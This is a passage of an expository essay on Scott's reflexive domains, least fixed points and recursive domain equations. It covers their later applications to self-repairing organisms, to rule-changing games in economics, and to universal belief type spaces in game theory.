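| E | NNA, NEA, NAA, EEA, EAA | NNA |
| A | AAA | AAA |

Each embedding is the least element of its row. The other entries add only detail that D₁ cannot distinguish.

### Why the limit matches its functions

An element of the limit, D∞, is an infinite sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … with xₙ in Dₙ, in which each entry is the projection of the next. For example, the identity function is the sequence that begins ⊥, E, NEA and continues with the identity functions on D₂, D₃ and so on. One sequence is below another if each of its entries is below the other's corresponding entry.

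Any element d of a stage Dₙ yields such a sequence. Projecting d repeatedly gives the earlier entries, and embedding it repeatedly gives the later ones. D∞ therefore contains a copy of each stage. It is also the limit of those copies, since the entries of any x in D∞, viewed as elements of D∞, rise towards x. D∞ is called the bilimit of the stages because it is their limit through both the projections and the embeddings.

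Elements of D∞ can act on each other, because xₙ₊₁ is a function on Dₙ and yₙ is an element of Dₙ. Define

x(y) = the limit of xₙ₊₁(yₙ) as n increases.

So each x determines a continuous function from D∞ to D∞. For an isomorphism, each continuous function must also determine an x, and the two translations must undo each other.

Let f be any continuous function from D∞ to D∞. For each n, let fₙ₊₁ be the function on Dₙ that takes d, treats it as an element of D∞, applies f, and keeps only entry n of the result. Projecting fₙ₊₂ means giving it inputs from Dₙ and projecting its outputs to Dₙ, which yields fₙ₊₁. Each function in the sequence f₁, f₂, f₃, … is therefore the projection of the next, and putting the projection of f₁ at the front gives an element of D∞.

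This element acts exactly as f does. Any y is the limit of its entries yₙ, so by continuity f(y) is the limit of f(yₙ). Each f(yₙ) is in turn the limit of its own entries. Taking entry n of f(yₙ) and letting n increase covers both limits at once, and entry n of f(yₙ) is fₙ₊₁(yₙ). So

f(y) = the limit of fₙ₊₁(yₙ),

which is the definition of how the new element acts on y. A function that was not continuous could do something at y that its behavior on the finite stages does not reveal, and the sequence would miss it.

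Now start instead from an element x and recover its entries from the function it determines. Take d in Dₙ and look at entry n of x(d). For every m from n upwards, xₘ₊₁(d) has the same entry n, namely xₙ₊₁(d), because xₙ₊₁ is the projection of xₘ₊₁. The recovered entry is therefore xₙ₊₁, and x₀ follows by projection. Hence

D∞ ≅ [D∞ → D∞].

de Jong (2024), in *Domain Theory in Univalent Foundations I*, rebuilds D∞ without the law of excluded middle or the axiom of choice, and checks every step with the proof assistant Agda.

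More than one space satisfies the equation, so requiring agents and policies to match leaves open which agents exist. Scott points out that, with the same two-element D₀, projecting each function to its value at ⊤ instead of ⊥, and embedding ⊤ as E, produces a different limit. In the original version, ⊤ is already present at the first stage, so a directed set can have ⊤ as its limit only if ⊤ is a member. In the alternative, elements below ⊤ can approach it. David Park proved that the fixed-point operation also obeys different laws in the two spaces. The construction can also start from much larger lattices, and Scott showed that almost any topological space fits inside some version of D∞.

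### Starting from one point

If D₀ has only one element, there is only one function from D₀ to itself, so D₁ also has one element, and so does every later stage. The limit is then a single point, which satisfies D ≅ [D → D] only trivially.

Scott avoided this by starting with two elements. Another way is to change the equation by lifting, which adds a new bottom below all the elements of a domain. Writing [X → X]⊥ for the lifted function space, the equation becomes

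X ≅ [X → X]⊥.

A single point now has one function to itself, and lifting adds an element to make two. Two elements have three continuous functions to themselves, and lifting makes four, arranged in a chain. This chain has 35 order-preserving functions to itself, and lifting makes 36. The stages therefore grow even when they start from a single point, and their limit is a solution with infinitely many elements.

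The new bottom also reflects a difference between programs. Ong (1988), in *The Lazy Lambda Calculus*, studies functional languages in which evaluation stops as soon as it produces a function, without evaluating the function's body. In such a language, λx.⊥ is a function that gives no answer to any input, whereas ⊥ is a computation that never produces a function. D∞ identifies the two because its bottom is the function that always returns ⊥, but the lifted equation separates them. If the elements are agents, the lifted equation distinguishes an agent that starts but never responds from one that never starts.

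### The least fixed point

Every Scott-continuous function f from a domain to itself has a fixed point, and one can approach it by starting with no information and applying f repeatedly:

⊥, f(⊥), f(f(⊥)), f(f(f(⊥))), …

Since ⊥ is below everything, ⊥ ⊑ f(⊥). Applying f to both sides gives f(⊥) ⊑ f(f(⊥)), and so on, so the sequence ⊥, f(⊥), f(f(⊥)), … rises and has a limit, x. By continuity, f(x) is the limit of f(⊥), f(f(⊥)), …, which is the same sequence without its first term. Dropping that term doesn't change the limit, so f(x) = x. If y is any other fixed point, then ⊥ ⊑ y, and applying f repeatedly shows that every term is below y. So x ⊑ y, and x is the least fixed point.

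For example, let f(s) be the log that starts with c, followed by s with every c and h swapped. The sequence is ⊥, c, ch, chc, chch, …, and the least fixed point is the infinite log that alternates between the two routes. Each step adds one more day's entry. If f only swaps the entries, without adding c in front, then f(⊥) = ⊥ and every term of the sequence is ⊥. The function that returns its input unchanged also has ⊥ as its least fixed point, even though every log is a fixed point of it.

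Let fix be the operator that takes each continuous function on a domain D to its least fixed point. It is itself Scott-continuous. For any fixed number n, applying f to ⊥ n times depends continuously on f, because application is continuous in both the function and its argument. Suppose that g is the limit of a directed set of functions. Writing fⁿ(⊥) for the result of n applications,

fix(g) = the limit over n of gⁿ(⊥) = the limit over n, and over the functions f in the set, of fⁿ(⊥).

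The order of the two limits doesn't matter, since both are least upper bounds. Taking the limit over n first gives fix(f) for each f, so fix(g) is the limit of those values. Continuous functions are elements of D∞, so Scott can treat fix as an element of the same space as the functions it acts on.

### What happens to Lawvere's contradiction

D∞ satisfies the hypothesis of Lawvere's theorem, since its elements map onto all continuous functions from D∞ to itself. Every such function therefore has a fixed point, as the proof above also shows.

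The two arguments find the fixed point in different ways. For a function t, Lawvere's proof defines a policy p that sends each a to t(a(a)), and the fixed point is p acting on itself. In the lambda calculus this is

(λa.t(aa))(λa.t(aa)),

which Haskell Curry called the paradoxical combinator when one regards it as a function of t. Taking "not" for t gives Russell's paradox, because the term is then equal to its own negation. Scott's iteration starts from ⊥ and involves no self-application. Scott reports that Park proved in 1969 that in a wide class of well-behaved models the two methods give the same element, the least fixed point.

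Russell's paradox therefore has a harmless value, ⊥. In the domain {⊥, true, false}, negation swaps true and false. To preserve the order, it must send ⊥ to an element below both, and only ⊥ qualifies. So ⊥ is the only fixed point of negation, which makes it the value of the paradoxical term. Church's idea that such terms lack a truth value works here because ⊥ is an element of the space with its own place in the order.

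The contrarian driver belongs to a space of this kind as long as she does nothing until she receives a forecast. If the forecast has to match her choice, the least fixed point is the outcome in which no forecast arrives and she never leaves. This outcome is consistent, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has to publish a forecast.

The driver who takes the coast when no forecast has arrived by noon needs a different treatment. If ⊥ represents the missing forecast, her policy sends ⊥ to "coast" and a forecast of "coast" to "highway", which does not preserve the order. Requiring continuity would therefore exclude her, although she is easy to build. Grodin separates ⊥ from a value that reports a failure, and the same distinction helps here because she observes that noon has come. If her input is a stream that records the passing hours along with any forecast, then "noon, and no forecast yet"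 is definite information, and her policy is Scott-continuous. A forecaster who waits to see what she does now has a fixed point other than silence, in which noon passes, she takes the coast, and a forecast of "coast" arrives too late to influence her.

### A method for other equations

Scott had noticed that his construction also solved equations other than D ≅ [D → D]. In *The Category-Theoretic Solution of Recursive Domain Equations*, Smyth and Plotkin (1982) turned it into a general method. They treat an equation between spaces, X ≅ F(X), as a larger version of the equation x = f(x) inside one domain.

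| Inside a domain | Among domains |
|---|---|
| An element x | A domain X |
| x ⊑ y | An embedding of X in Y |
| ⊥ | The domain with one point |
| A continuous function f | A construction F that carries embeddings to embeddings and preserves bilimits |
| The limit of ⊥, f(⊥), f(f(⊥)), … | The bilimit of the one-point domain 1, F(1), F(F(1)), … |
| The least fixed point | The initial solution |

A solution is initial if it has exactly one structure-preserving map to each other solution. The initial solution of D ≅ [D → D] has only one element. Scott's D∞ is a different solution because its construction starts from D₀ rather than from a single point. Smyth and Plotkin show that D∞ is essentially the initial solution among those that come with a map from D₀, much as a function can have a least fixed point above a given element.

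Enlarging X creates a difficulty for function spaces because it adds inputs as well as outputs. If Y contains X, a function on X isn't defined on the rest of Y. The projection from Y to X solves this, as it does in Scott's stages. To extend the function to Y, we project each input to X, apply the function, and embed the result in Y.

Smyth and Plotkin prove that, for the usual kinds of domain, a construction preserves bilimits if its action on individual functions preserves their order and the limits of rising sequences of them. This is easier to check than bilimits directly. Pairs, lifting and function spaces of domains meet the condition. So do powerdomains, whose elements represent the possible results of a nondeterministic program and which can also serve as spaces of beliefs. Function spaces built from sets and partial functions (functions that may have no value for some inputs) do not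 meet it, which is expected, since counting shows that the equation has no solution there.

The method also solves several equations at once. One of Smyth and Plotkin's examples describes trees with labeled nodes. A tree is a label together with a forest, and a forest is either empty or a tree together with another forest. Each definition refers to the other, so Smyth and Plotkin treat the pair (trees, forests) as a single unknown and build both spaces stage by stage.

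The same method solves the equation for embedded agents, A ≅ [E × A → X]. Let X be {⊥, coast, highway} and let the surroundings E have one state. The construction starts with a one-point A. The next stage has three agents, one for each output, and the stage after that has eleven. Nine of the eleven wait to see which route the other agent takes, and they cover every way of assigning one of the three outputs to each route. The other two choose a route without waiting. The limit has an agent for every continuous policy. For two populations that respond to each other, the method solves A ≅ [B → X] and B ≅ [A → Y] together, which produces domains of game strategies.

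### A looser notion of reflexive domain

A reflexive domain D, in the strict sense, is isomorphic to its function space [D → D]. Scott also used a looser notion, in which [D → D] only has to be a retract of D, so several elements of D may represent the same function. According to nLab, a retract is enough for the lambda calculus rule that λx.M applied to N gives M with N in place of x. An isomorphism also makes λx.Mx equal to M, provided x does not occur in M, so that terms with the same behavior are equal.

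The standard example is Pω, the domain of all sets of natural numbers. *Data Types as Lattices* (Scott 1976) uses it as a single space for modelling many kinds of data. A set is below any set that contains it, so ⊥ is the empty set. Gordon Plotkin had found a model of the same kind in 1972.

Pω needs no infinite tower of stages. A continuous function on sets of natural numbers amounts to a collection of rules of the form "if the input contains the finite set E, put m in the output". There are only as many such rules as natural numbers, so each rule can have its own number. A set of numbers therefore also represents a set of rules, and hence a function.

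Scott numbers the finite sets using binary notation. Since 5 = 2⁰ + 2², set number 5 is {0, 2}. He then gives the pair (n, m) the code ½(n + m)(n + m + 1) + m. The pair (5, 3) has the code ½ × 8 × 9 + 3 = 39, so 39 encodes the rule "if the input contains 0 and 2, put 3 in the output". As a function, the set {39} applies this one rule. To apply {39} to itself, one checks whether it contains 0 and 2. It doesn't, so the result is the empty set.

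Different sets can represent the same function. Set number 7 is {0, 1, 2}, and the pair (7, 3) has the code 58, for the rule "if the input contains 0, 1 and 2, put 3 in the output". Any input that triggers rule 58 also triggers rule 39, so {39} and {39, 58} behave identically. They are still different elements, and a third element can treat them differently, for instance by outputting 0 whenever its input contains 58. Pω therefore contains some of the agents that an isomorphism excludes, those that react to how another agent works. Because of continuity, however, an element of Pω can respond to the presence of rule 58 in its input but not to its absence.

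Pω offers another way to solve domain equations. A retraction is a continuous function r from Pω to itself with r(r(x)) = r(x), so applying it a second time changes nothing. The sets that r leaves unchanged form a domain inside Pω. One can then rewrite an equation between domains as an equation between retractions and solve it with an ordinary least fixed point, since retractions are continuous functions. Grodin works through a version of this method using streams of bits in which some bits may be missing. The solutions include a type C isomorphic to the continuous partial functions from C to {0, 1}.

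## Early uses in biology and economics, from 1984

Scott built reflexive domains to give meaning to programs, which can act on themselves. From 1984 onward, biologists and economists tried to use his methods to describe other systems that act on themselves. For example, the enzymes that run a cell's chemistry are also products of that chemistry, and a parliament can vote on its own voting rules.

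### Fixed points and retracts

The biologist Francisco Varela had helped develop the theory of autopoiesis, which treats a living thing as a network of processes that produces its own components. In *Self-reference and fixed points* (1984), he and the mathematician Jorge Soto-Andrade proved a stronger form of Lawvere's theorem and then investigated its converse, asking whether fixed points always come from self-reference.

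A space has the fixed-point property if every admissible function from the space to itself has a fixed point. Retracts inherit this property. Suppose X is a retract of D, with s the map into D and r the map back. Take any admissible function f on X. Applying r, then f, then s gives a function on D. If D has the fixed-point property, this function has a fixed point d, so

s(f(r(d))) = d.

Applying r to both sides gives f(r(d)) = r(d), so r(d) is a fixed point of f. Soto-Andrade and Varela conjectured that every structure with the fixed-point property is a retract of some reflexive domain.

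They proved the conjecture for chain-complete posets (ordered sets where every rising chain has a limit) and the continuous functions between them. Scott's construction suggests why it should hold when such a poset X has a least element. If the construction starts with D₀ = X, then X is a retract of the resulting D∞.

The numbers from 0 to 1 in their usual order form a poset of this kind. However, Scott-continuous functions on them preserve the order, so the output never falls as the input rises. The contrarian driver who hears a forecast of q takes the coast with probability 1 − q, which falls as q rises, so this policy is not Scott-continuous. The proof therefore leaves open whether a space of agents can cover every policy that is continuous in the ordinary sense.

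The term "reflexive domain" later acquired a broader meaning in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. Louis Kauffman, a knot theorist who had collaborated with Varela, was interested in observers who belong to the system they observe. His *Reflexivity and Eigenform* defines a reflexive domain as a set D whose elements correspond one to one with "a selected collection" of functions from D to itself. D needs no order or topology, and it may grow as people define new transformations and add them as elements. Scott's D∞, by contrast, is complete from the start, and continuity determines which functions correspond to its elements.

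Kauffman uses Lawvere's argument to show that every selected function F has a fixed point, which he calls an eigenform. The argument requires the selection to include the function that sends each x to F(x(x)), but the definition does not guarantee this. For example, D could be {0, 1}, with 0 standing for the function that leaves both elements alone and 1 for the function that swaps them. If these are the only selected functions, D matches its selected functions exactly, but the swap has no fixed point. Here the argument needs the constant function with value 1, which is not in the selection. Scott's domains avoid this problem because they select the continuous functions, and chaining continuous functions always gives another continuous function.

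### An organism that repairs itself

Robert Rosen, a mathematical biologist, began in 1958 to describe organisms as metabolism-repair systems. Let A be the nutrients, B the products of metabolism, and f the metabolism itself, which turns A into B. The catalysts that carry out f wear out, so the organism needs a repair process Φ that uses B to make f again. Φ wears out too, and a further process β makes it again from f. This gives

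B = f(A), f = Φ(B), Φ = β(f).

Something now has to make β, something else has to make that, and so on without end. Rosen wanted to stop the regress by getting β from components the organism already has. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) present his solution as β = B in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, a survey that grew out of a workshop. The equation means that the products of metabolism also carry out replication.

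Soto-Andrade, Jaramillo and colleagues, in *Ouroboros avatars*, interpret Rosen's solution differently. On their account, he assumed that only one Φ satisfies Φ(b) = f, where b is the organism's actual product. Then β is the operation that takes f to that Φ, and nothing else has to construct β. For ordinary functions the assumption almost always fails, because Φ(b) = f fixes only the value of Φ at b. It can hold if fewer functions are allowed.

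One of their examples uses the digits 0 to 9, with arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result. The admissible functions are multiplications by a fixed digit. The nutrient is 3 and f is multiplication by 9, so the product b is 7, the last digit of 27. Φ has to turn 7 into 9, so it must be multiplication by 7, since 7 × 7 = 49. β has to turn f into Φ, that is, 9 into 7, so it must be multiplication by 3, since 9 × 3 = 27. The digits 7 and 3 are inverses because 7 × 3 = 21 ends in 1, and Soto-Andrade and colleagues conclude that β corresponds to the inverse of b and not to b.

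Soto-Andrade and colleagues also explore continuing the regress, where each new process must produce the one before it. In this example, the processes are multiplication by 9, 7, 3, 9, 3, 7, and then the same six digits repeated forever. By analogy with Scott's limit, they treat the endless sequence as a single object that should satisfy f(f) = f, but they do not rigorously prove that step.

With β = B, the products B also have to act as a function, which the untyped lambda calculus allows. Abramsky and colleagues report that Matteo Mossio and others found a term that solves the equations. One can derive a solution by substitution. Replacing β by B gives Φ = B(f), so f = B(f)(B). Replacing B by f(A) then leaves one equation with one unknown:

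f = f(A)(f)(f(A)).

So f is a fixed point of the function that takes x to x(A)(x)(x(A)). In D∞ this function is continuous, so it has a fixed point whatever A is. B and Φ follow from f.

The equations have solutions in a reflexive domain, but they do not distinguish solutions that describe a living organism from trivial ones. The least fixed point is ⊥, because ⊥ applied to anything in D∞ gives ⊥. The metabolism, its products and the repair process are then all ⊥. Other solutions exist, but they can be trivial too. For example, if A is the identity function, f, B and Φ can all be the identity as well, in which case the organism returns its nutrients unchanged.

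A small chemical network from Soto-Andrade and colleagues is a concrete example of the same difficulty. The environment supplies molecules S, T and U, which combine in three reactions.

| Reactants | Catalyst | Product |
|---|---|---|
| S and T | STU | ST |
| S and U | STU | SU |
| ST and U | SU | STU |

In each round, every reaction whose reactants and catalyst are present makes its product, and any molecule that is neither newly made nor supplied disappears. If all six molecules are present, all six are present again after the next round, so the full set is a fixed point. The three supplied molecules alone are also a fixed point, because no reaction runs without a catalyst. Iterating from the empty set reaches this inert mixture, the smallest fixed point under inclusion, and stops there. Adding only STU to the mixture starts a cycle that alternates between STU and the pair ST and SU. A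 living network is a larger fixed point, and whether the chemistry reaches it depends on the starting mixture.

Abramsky and colleagues see a large gap between such sketches and plausible biological mechanisms. They suggest that processes running side by side may describe living things better than functions applied one at a time. *Closing the Loop* (2024) adds time to a later version of Rosen's systems, so that parts of an organism can make one another in successive steps.

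### Rules for changing the rules

In economics, a similar regress arises from the rules under which people make decisions. *Some economic applications of Scott domains* (Vassilakis, 1992) begins with majority voting. For almost any set of preferences, every alternative loses to some other alternative by a strict majority, so whoever controls the order of the votes can bring about any result. Vassilakis cites the political scientist William Riker, who expected people who keep losing under one set of rules to try to change it. Those people then have reasons to care about the rules for changing rules, the rules for changing those, and so on.

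His other example is a game g in which two players divide a dollar by announcing claims at the same time. If the claims add up to more than a dollar, neither player gets anything. Every exact division is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing their own claim alone. If one player expects an even split and claims 1/2, while the other expects the larger share of an uneven split and claims 2/3, they get nothing. Each would like to propose a procedure for choosing a division before they play.

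Vassilakis constructs a larger game, F(g), whose strategies include such proposals. Let A₁ and A₂ be the players' strategy spaces in g. To make them domains, one can add ⊥ below the ordinary strategies and give it a payoff so low that nobody chooses it. In F(g), each player proposes a mechanism, which is a probability distribution over pairs of actions that recommends one action to each player. Each player also chooses a rule for responding to the two recommendations they receive, one from each proposal. The first player's strategy space in F(g) is therefore

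B₁ = Δ(A₁ × A₂) × [A₁ × A₁ → A₁],

where Δ stands for the set of probability distributions and the square brackets for the Scott-continuous functions. The response rules are there because nobody has to obey a recommendation.

Suppose the first player proposes an even split and the second proposes 1/3 for the first player and 2/3 for the second. The outcome depends on whose proposal each of them follows.

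| First player follows | Second player follows | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first player's proposal | the first player's proposal | 1/2 and 1/2 | both receive their claims |
| the second player's proposal | the second player's proposal | 1/3 and 2/3 | both receive their claims |
| the first player's proposal | the second player's proposal | 1/2 and 2/3 | neither receives anything |
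| the second player's proposal | the first player's proposal | 1/3 and 1/2 | both receive their claims, and 1/6 is left over |

The players now have to coordinate on a proposal instead of a division, and they have a reason to negotiate about the proposal too. F(F(g)) contains those negotiations. Its mechanisms recommend which mechanism to propose in F(g) and how to respond to the proposals there.

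The definition of F(g) has a weakness for bargaining because Vassilakis computes the two players' actions as if they were independent, so a shared coin toss cannot link them. A mediator might toss a coin to decide which player gets 2/3 and which gets 1/3. If both players obey, each receives 1/2 on average. But when their actions are computed independently, both claim 2/3 and get nothing a quarter of the time, and both claim only 1/3 another quarter of the time, so each player's average falls to 1/3.

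Every strategy of g has a counterpart in F(g), where the player proposes ⊥ and takes the same action whatever the recommendations are. The payoffs agree, so F(g) contains a copy of g, F(F(g)) contains a copy of F(g), and so on. Vassilakis applies Smyth and Plotkin's method to this sequence and obtains a limit, the universal game X(g). It includes every strategy from every level, merges copies of the same strategy, and is the smallest game that does both. F preserves limits of this kind, so X(g) is a fixed point of F:

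X(g) ≅ F(X(g)).

A proposal to change the rules of X(g) is thus already a strategy in X(g).

Alameddine (1990), in *Some Problems of Infinite Regress in Social-Choice Models*, applies an earlier version of this construction to a debate about justice. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued that principles of justice are those that rational people would agree on in a fair bargain. Alameddine objects that fairness is itself a principle of justice, so the people bargaining would have to agree on it too. Alameddine also explains why standard fixed-point theorems do not resolve the regress. They concern functions from a set to itself, but F turns games into other games, so its domain would have to be the collection of all sets, which is not a set.

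### Predicting play in the universal game

The universal game contains every way to change the rules but does not determine which rules the players will choose. Determining this requires a solution concept, a rule that predicts the outcome of any game. Vassilakis compares solution concepts to the operator fix, which applies the same procedure in every domain. He requires a solution concept to respect limits and the embeddings between games, so that its predictions for finite games determine its predictions for all other games. The solution concepts that meet this requirement themselves form a domain.

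Vassilakis calls a solution concept coordination-proof if allowing the players to negotiate would not change its prediction. To test this, one uses the concept to predict play in X(g), works out what the players would then do in g, and compares the result with the concept's prediction for g. The concept appears on both sides of the comparison, so a coordination-proof concept is again a fixed point. He shows that repeating the procedure turns any permitted solution concept into a coordination-proof one.

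However, the construction permits only solution concepts that give exactly one prediction for each game, which excludes Nash equilibrium. Even if g has only one equilibrium, X(g) will usually have several. Vassilakis left open how to extend this to concepts with several predictions. The construction completes the space of choices, but he also left open which institutions the players would end up with, even in the simplest games.

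Abramsky and colleagues call this work a "remarkable tour de force" but think domain theory itself limited it. In their view, the theory lets a space contain its own functions only if partial functions are allowed. A missing answer, written ⊥, corresponds to an endless loop in a program, but it is less clear what it would mean for a player in a game to choose ⊥. Vassilakis handles this by penalizing ⊥ so heavily that no player would choose it.

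Abramsky and colleagues also say that standard solution concepts lose some of their intended features when transferred to domains, because powerdomains do not behave like ordinary collections of sets. A concept such as Nash equilibrium assigns a set of outcomes to each game. But if l, m and h are strategies with l ⊑ m ⊑ h, Gordon Plotkin's powerdomain identifies the set {l, h} with {l, m, h}, so it cannot record whether m is an equilibrium.

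### Preferences about preferences

Vassilakis later used a method based on distances instead of an information order. The navigation service could approach the correct forecast from any starting point because its reaction function R is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks all distances by at least some fixed factor, here one half. R cannot have two fixed points, because it would have to both preserve and halve the distance between them.

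In *Universal Preference Spaces for Expected Utility via a Banach-type Functorial Fixed Point*, Arvanitis, Argyropoulos and Vassilakis (2025) apply this idea to whole spaces. They consider a person who is unsure what she wants, unsure how to resolve that uncertainty, and so on. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and she values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' numbers. If she is unsure which utility function is hers, she has preferences over utility functions too, and needs another utility function to evaluate them.

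Fix a number λ between 0 and 1. Given a space X of outcomes with distances between them, the next space contains the utility functions on X whose values at any two outcomes differ by at most λ times the distance between those outcomes. This construction is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two maps from one space to another by at most λ. Arvanitis and colleagues use a theorem about such contractions to prove that the construction has a canonical fixed point, which is both the smallest and the largest solution.

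The construction can start from a single point. A utility function on one outcome is one number, so the next space is an interval. The space after that contains utility functions on the interval, and so on. Scott's construction never grows from a single point, but this one leads to a rich space that does not depend on a choice of initial outcomes.

The method also avoids the two problems that Abramsky and colleagues identify in domain theory. The spaces need no ⊥, and every utility function gives a number for every outcome. Arvanitis and colleagues can use ordinary sets instead of powerdomains. A closed set of utility functions can represent someone with incomplete preferences, who ranks one option above another only if all the functions in the set agree. Different sets are always a positive distance apart, so the construction does not merge them. The construction is still a contraction with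 this step added, and these preferences also have a canonical fixed point.

The fixed point solves a version of the equation for agents, A ≅ [A → X], where X is the interval of possible utilities. Each element assigns a utility to every element, including itself. The limit λ on how quickly utilities can change excludes some preferences. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a contrarian preference gives each element x the value 1 − x(x). The preference that values everything at 0 and the one that values everything at 1 are a distance of 1 apart. The contrarian preference gives them the values 1 and 0, a difference larger than λ, so it is not in the space.

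Arvanitis and colleagues also consider only one decision-maker. Their method has not yet produced a replacement for the universal game, in which other players can propose rules and respond to them.

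## Beliefs about beliefs in game theory, 1967–2010

When several people decide at the same time, each has to predict the others while they try to predict her. Suppose two firms set prices without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, on what it thinks the second firm expects the first firm's costs to be, and on an endless series of further beliefs about beliefs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of games whose players do not know all the rules. The problem grows with the number of players. With ten, each player has nine first-order expectations and 81 second-order ones, because each of the nine others also has nine expectations.

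Harsanyi found a way to avoid writing the regress out. He combined everything private about a player, including payoffs, resources and beliefs, into the player's "type". One can then imagine that a lottery assigns the types before the game starts. Everyone knows the odds of the lottery, but each player learns only their own type. From the odds and their own type, a player can work out probabilities for the other players' types, each of which includes its own beliefs. A short table of types can therefore represent an infinite list of expectations.

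### Reading beliefs from a table

Suppose Ann and Bob each choose the coast or the highway without seeing the other's choice. The types below come from an example in Siniscalchi's *Epistemic Game Theory* (2007), with routes in place of his abstract options. Ann has two possible types, A1 and A2, and each row shows the probabilities she gives to combinations of Bob's route and type.

| | Coast, B1 | Coast, B2 | Highway, B1 | Highway, B2 |
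|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

Bob's types have beliefs about Ann in the same form.

| | Coast, A1 | Coast, A2 | Highway, A1 | Highway, A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Ann is of type A1. Her first-order belief is that Bob will certainly take the coast. She is also certain that his type is B1, which gives equal probability to her two routes, so her second-order belief is that Bob will take the coast while thinking her equally likely to take either road. Her third-order belief comes from following B1's row back to Ann's types. She is certain that Bob gives probability 0.5 to her taking the coast and thinking he takes it with probability 0.3, and probability 0.5 to her taking the highway and being certain he takes the coast.

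No lottery that gives every type a chance could have produced these beliefs, because B1 gives probability 0.5 to A2, while A2 is certain that Bob is not B1. Harsanyi called beliefs consistent if they could come from a single lottery, and he also extended his theory to inconsistent beliefs. Influence diagrams are a compact way to draw games. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward recently added belief hierarchies to them to model agents that disagree about which game they are playing and don't share starting probabilities.

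### The universal type space

The table leaves out most possible beliefs. In it, Ann can't think that Bob is equally likely to take either road, for example. To leave nothing out, one needs a space T with a type for every possible belief about the other driver's route and type:

T ≅ Δ(S × T).

Here S is the set of the two routes, and Δ again stands for probability distributions. Ann and Bob face the same situation, so one T can serve both.

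The hierarchy of beliefs provides a way to build T. Ann's first-order belief is an element of Δ(S), which with two routes is a single number, the probability that Bob takes the coast. Her second-order belief is an element of Δ(S × Δ(S)), a distribution over pairs of Bob's route and Bob's number. Her third-order belief is a distribution over Bob's route together with his first-order and second-order beliefs:

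Δ(S × Δ(S) × Δ(S × Δ(S))).

Each level covers routes and beliefs jointly because separate beliefs about them would lose information. Suppose each driver wants to avoid the other, and Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to take either road and equally likely to expect her on either road. She considers him rational if she thinks he will take whichever road he expects to be empty, and irrational if she thinks he will take the road where he expects to meet her. Only the joint distribution distinguishes the two cases, and Siniscalchi notes that theories of rational play depend on this distinction.

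A second-order belief contains a belief about Bob's route, which has to agree with the first-order belief. A hierarchy is coherent if every level agrees with the ones below. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel showed in 1993 that a coherent hierarchy amounts to a single probability distribution over S and all of the other player's hierarchies. Their proof uses Kolmogorov's extension theorem. Given distributions over longer and longer initial parts of an infinite sequence, each agreeing with the one before, the theorem yields exactly one distribution over the whole sequence.

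The resulting distribution may still give some probability to incoherent hierarchies, since Ann can be coherent and doubt that Bob is. Brandenburger and Dekel removed these hierarchies in rounds, as Oyama's lecture slides *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (2015) explain. The first round kept only the coherent hierarchies, and each later round kept only those that give probability 1 to the other player's hierarchy having survived the round before. The hierarchies that survive every round form a space T* that matches Δ(S × T*) one to one, with continuous maps in both directions.

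Cantor's theorem does not rule this out. There are no more probability distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1 than there are numbers in that interval, because the probabilities of intervals with rational endpoints determine the whole distribution.

The existence proofs differ in what they assume about S. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, whose 1985 construction became the standard one, assumed that S is compact, which is true of closed and bounded sets of real numbers but not of the whole real line. Brandenburger and Dekel made assumptions that the real line does meet: S has a notion of distance in which no limits are missing, and a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point.

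In *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (1998), Heifetz and Samet dropped all assumptions about closeness and required only a collection of events that have probabilities. Without these assumptions, some coherent hierarchies do not correspond to any probability distribution over hierarchies, so Mertens and Zamir's method fails. Heifetz and Samet instead described each state of each type space by listing all the true statements that one can build from facts about S with "not", "and" and "this player gives that event at least probability p". Together, these descriptions form the universal type space. Each description corresponds to a probability distribution because the type space it came from supplies one.

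Siniscalchi distinguishes two further senses in which a type space can contain everything. A type space is terminal if every other type space fits inside it in exactly one way. It is complete if the map from types to beliefs is a surjection, so every possible belief belongs to some type. Brandenburger and Dekel's space is both terminal and complete. *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type* (2008) reports a proof by Martin Meier that the purely measure-theoretic universal space is also complete.

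*Data as Commodity* (2025), a paper on the pricing of information, describes the universal space as the correct general answer but useless for computation, because the second level already consists of distributions over a continuum. Applications still usually use small tables like the one for Ann and Bob. The universal space also describes beliefs at a single moment and does not explain how players learn.

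### Why beliefs are easier than policies

In the equation for types, T ≅ Δ(S × T), T appears on both sides, just as A does in the equation for agents, A ≅ [A → X]. But on the right-hand side, T is something players have beliefs about, whereas A is the input of a function.

If we add new types to T, a probability distribution over the old types is still a distribution over the larger set, with probability 0 for each new type. But a function on the old types is undefined on the new ones, which is why Scott had to project each input down a stage. Merging agents could also leave another agent without a well-defined policy, whereas merging types is harmless because their probabilities can be added.

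The stages therefore need no embeddings. Starting with a single point, denoted 1, they are

1, Δ(S), Δ(S × Δ(S)), Δ(S × Δ(S × Δ(S))), …

The third-order beliefs look simpler here because Bob's second-order belief already includes his first-order belief. Each stage maps to the previous one by dropping the highest-order beliefs.

Abramsky and Zvesper treat such constructions as a search for final coalgebras. Let F be a construction on spaces, such as F(T) = Δ(S × T). A coalgebra is a space C with a map from C to F(C). A type space is a coalgebra whose map takes each type to its belief. A coalgebra is final if every other coalgebra has exactly one structure-preserving map to it.

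A final coalgebra C, with structure map γ from C to F(C), always satisfies C ≅ F(C), by a lemma of Joachim Lambek. F(C) is also a coalgebra, with the map that applies γ inside F, so it has a structure-preserving map h to C. Applying γ and then h gives a structure-preserving map from C to itself. Because C is final, the only such map is the identity, so h undoes γ. Since h preserves structure, applying h and then γ is the same as applying γ and then h inside F, which is the identity on F(C). So γ is an isomorphism with inverse h.

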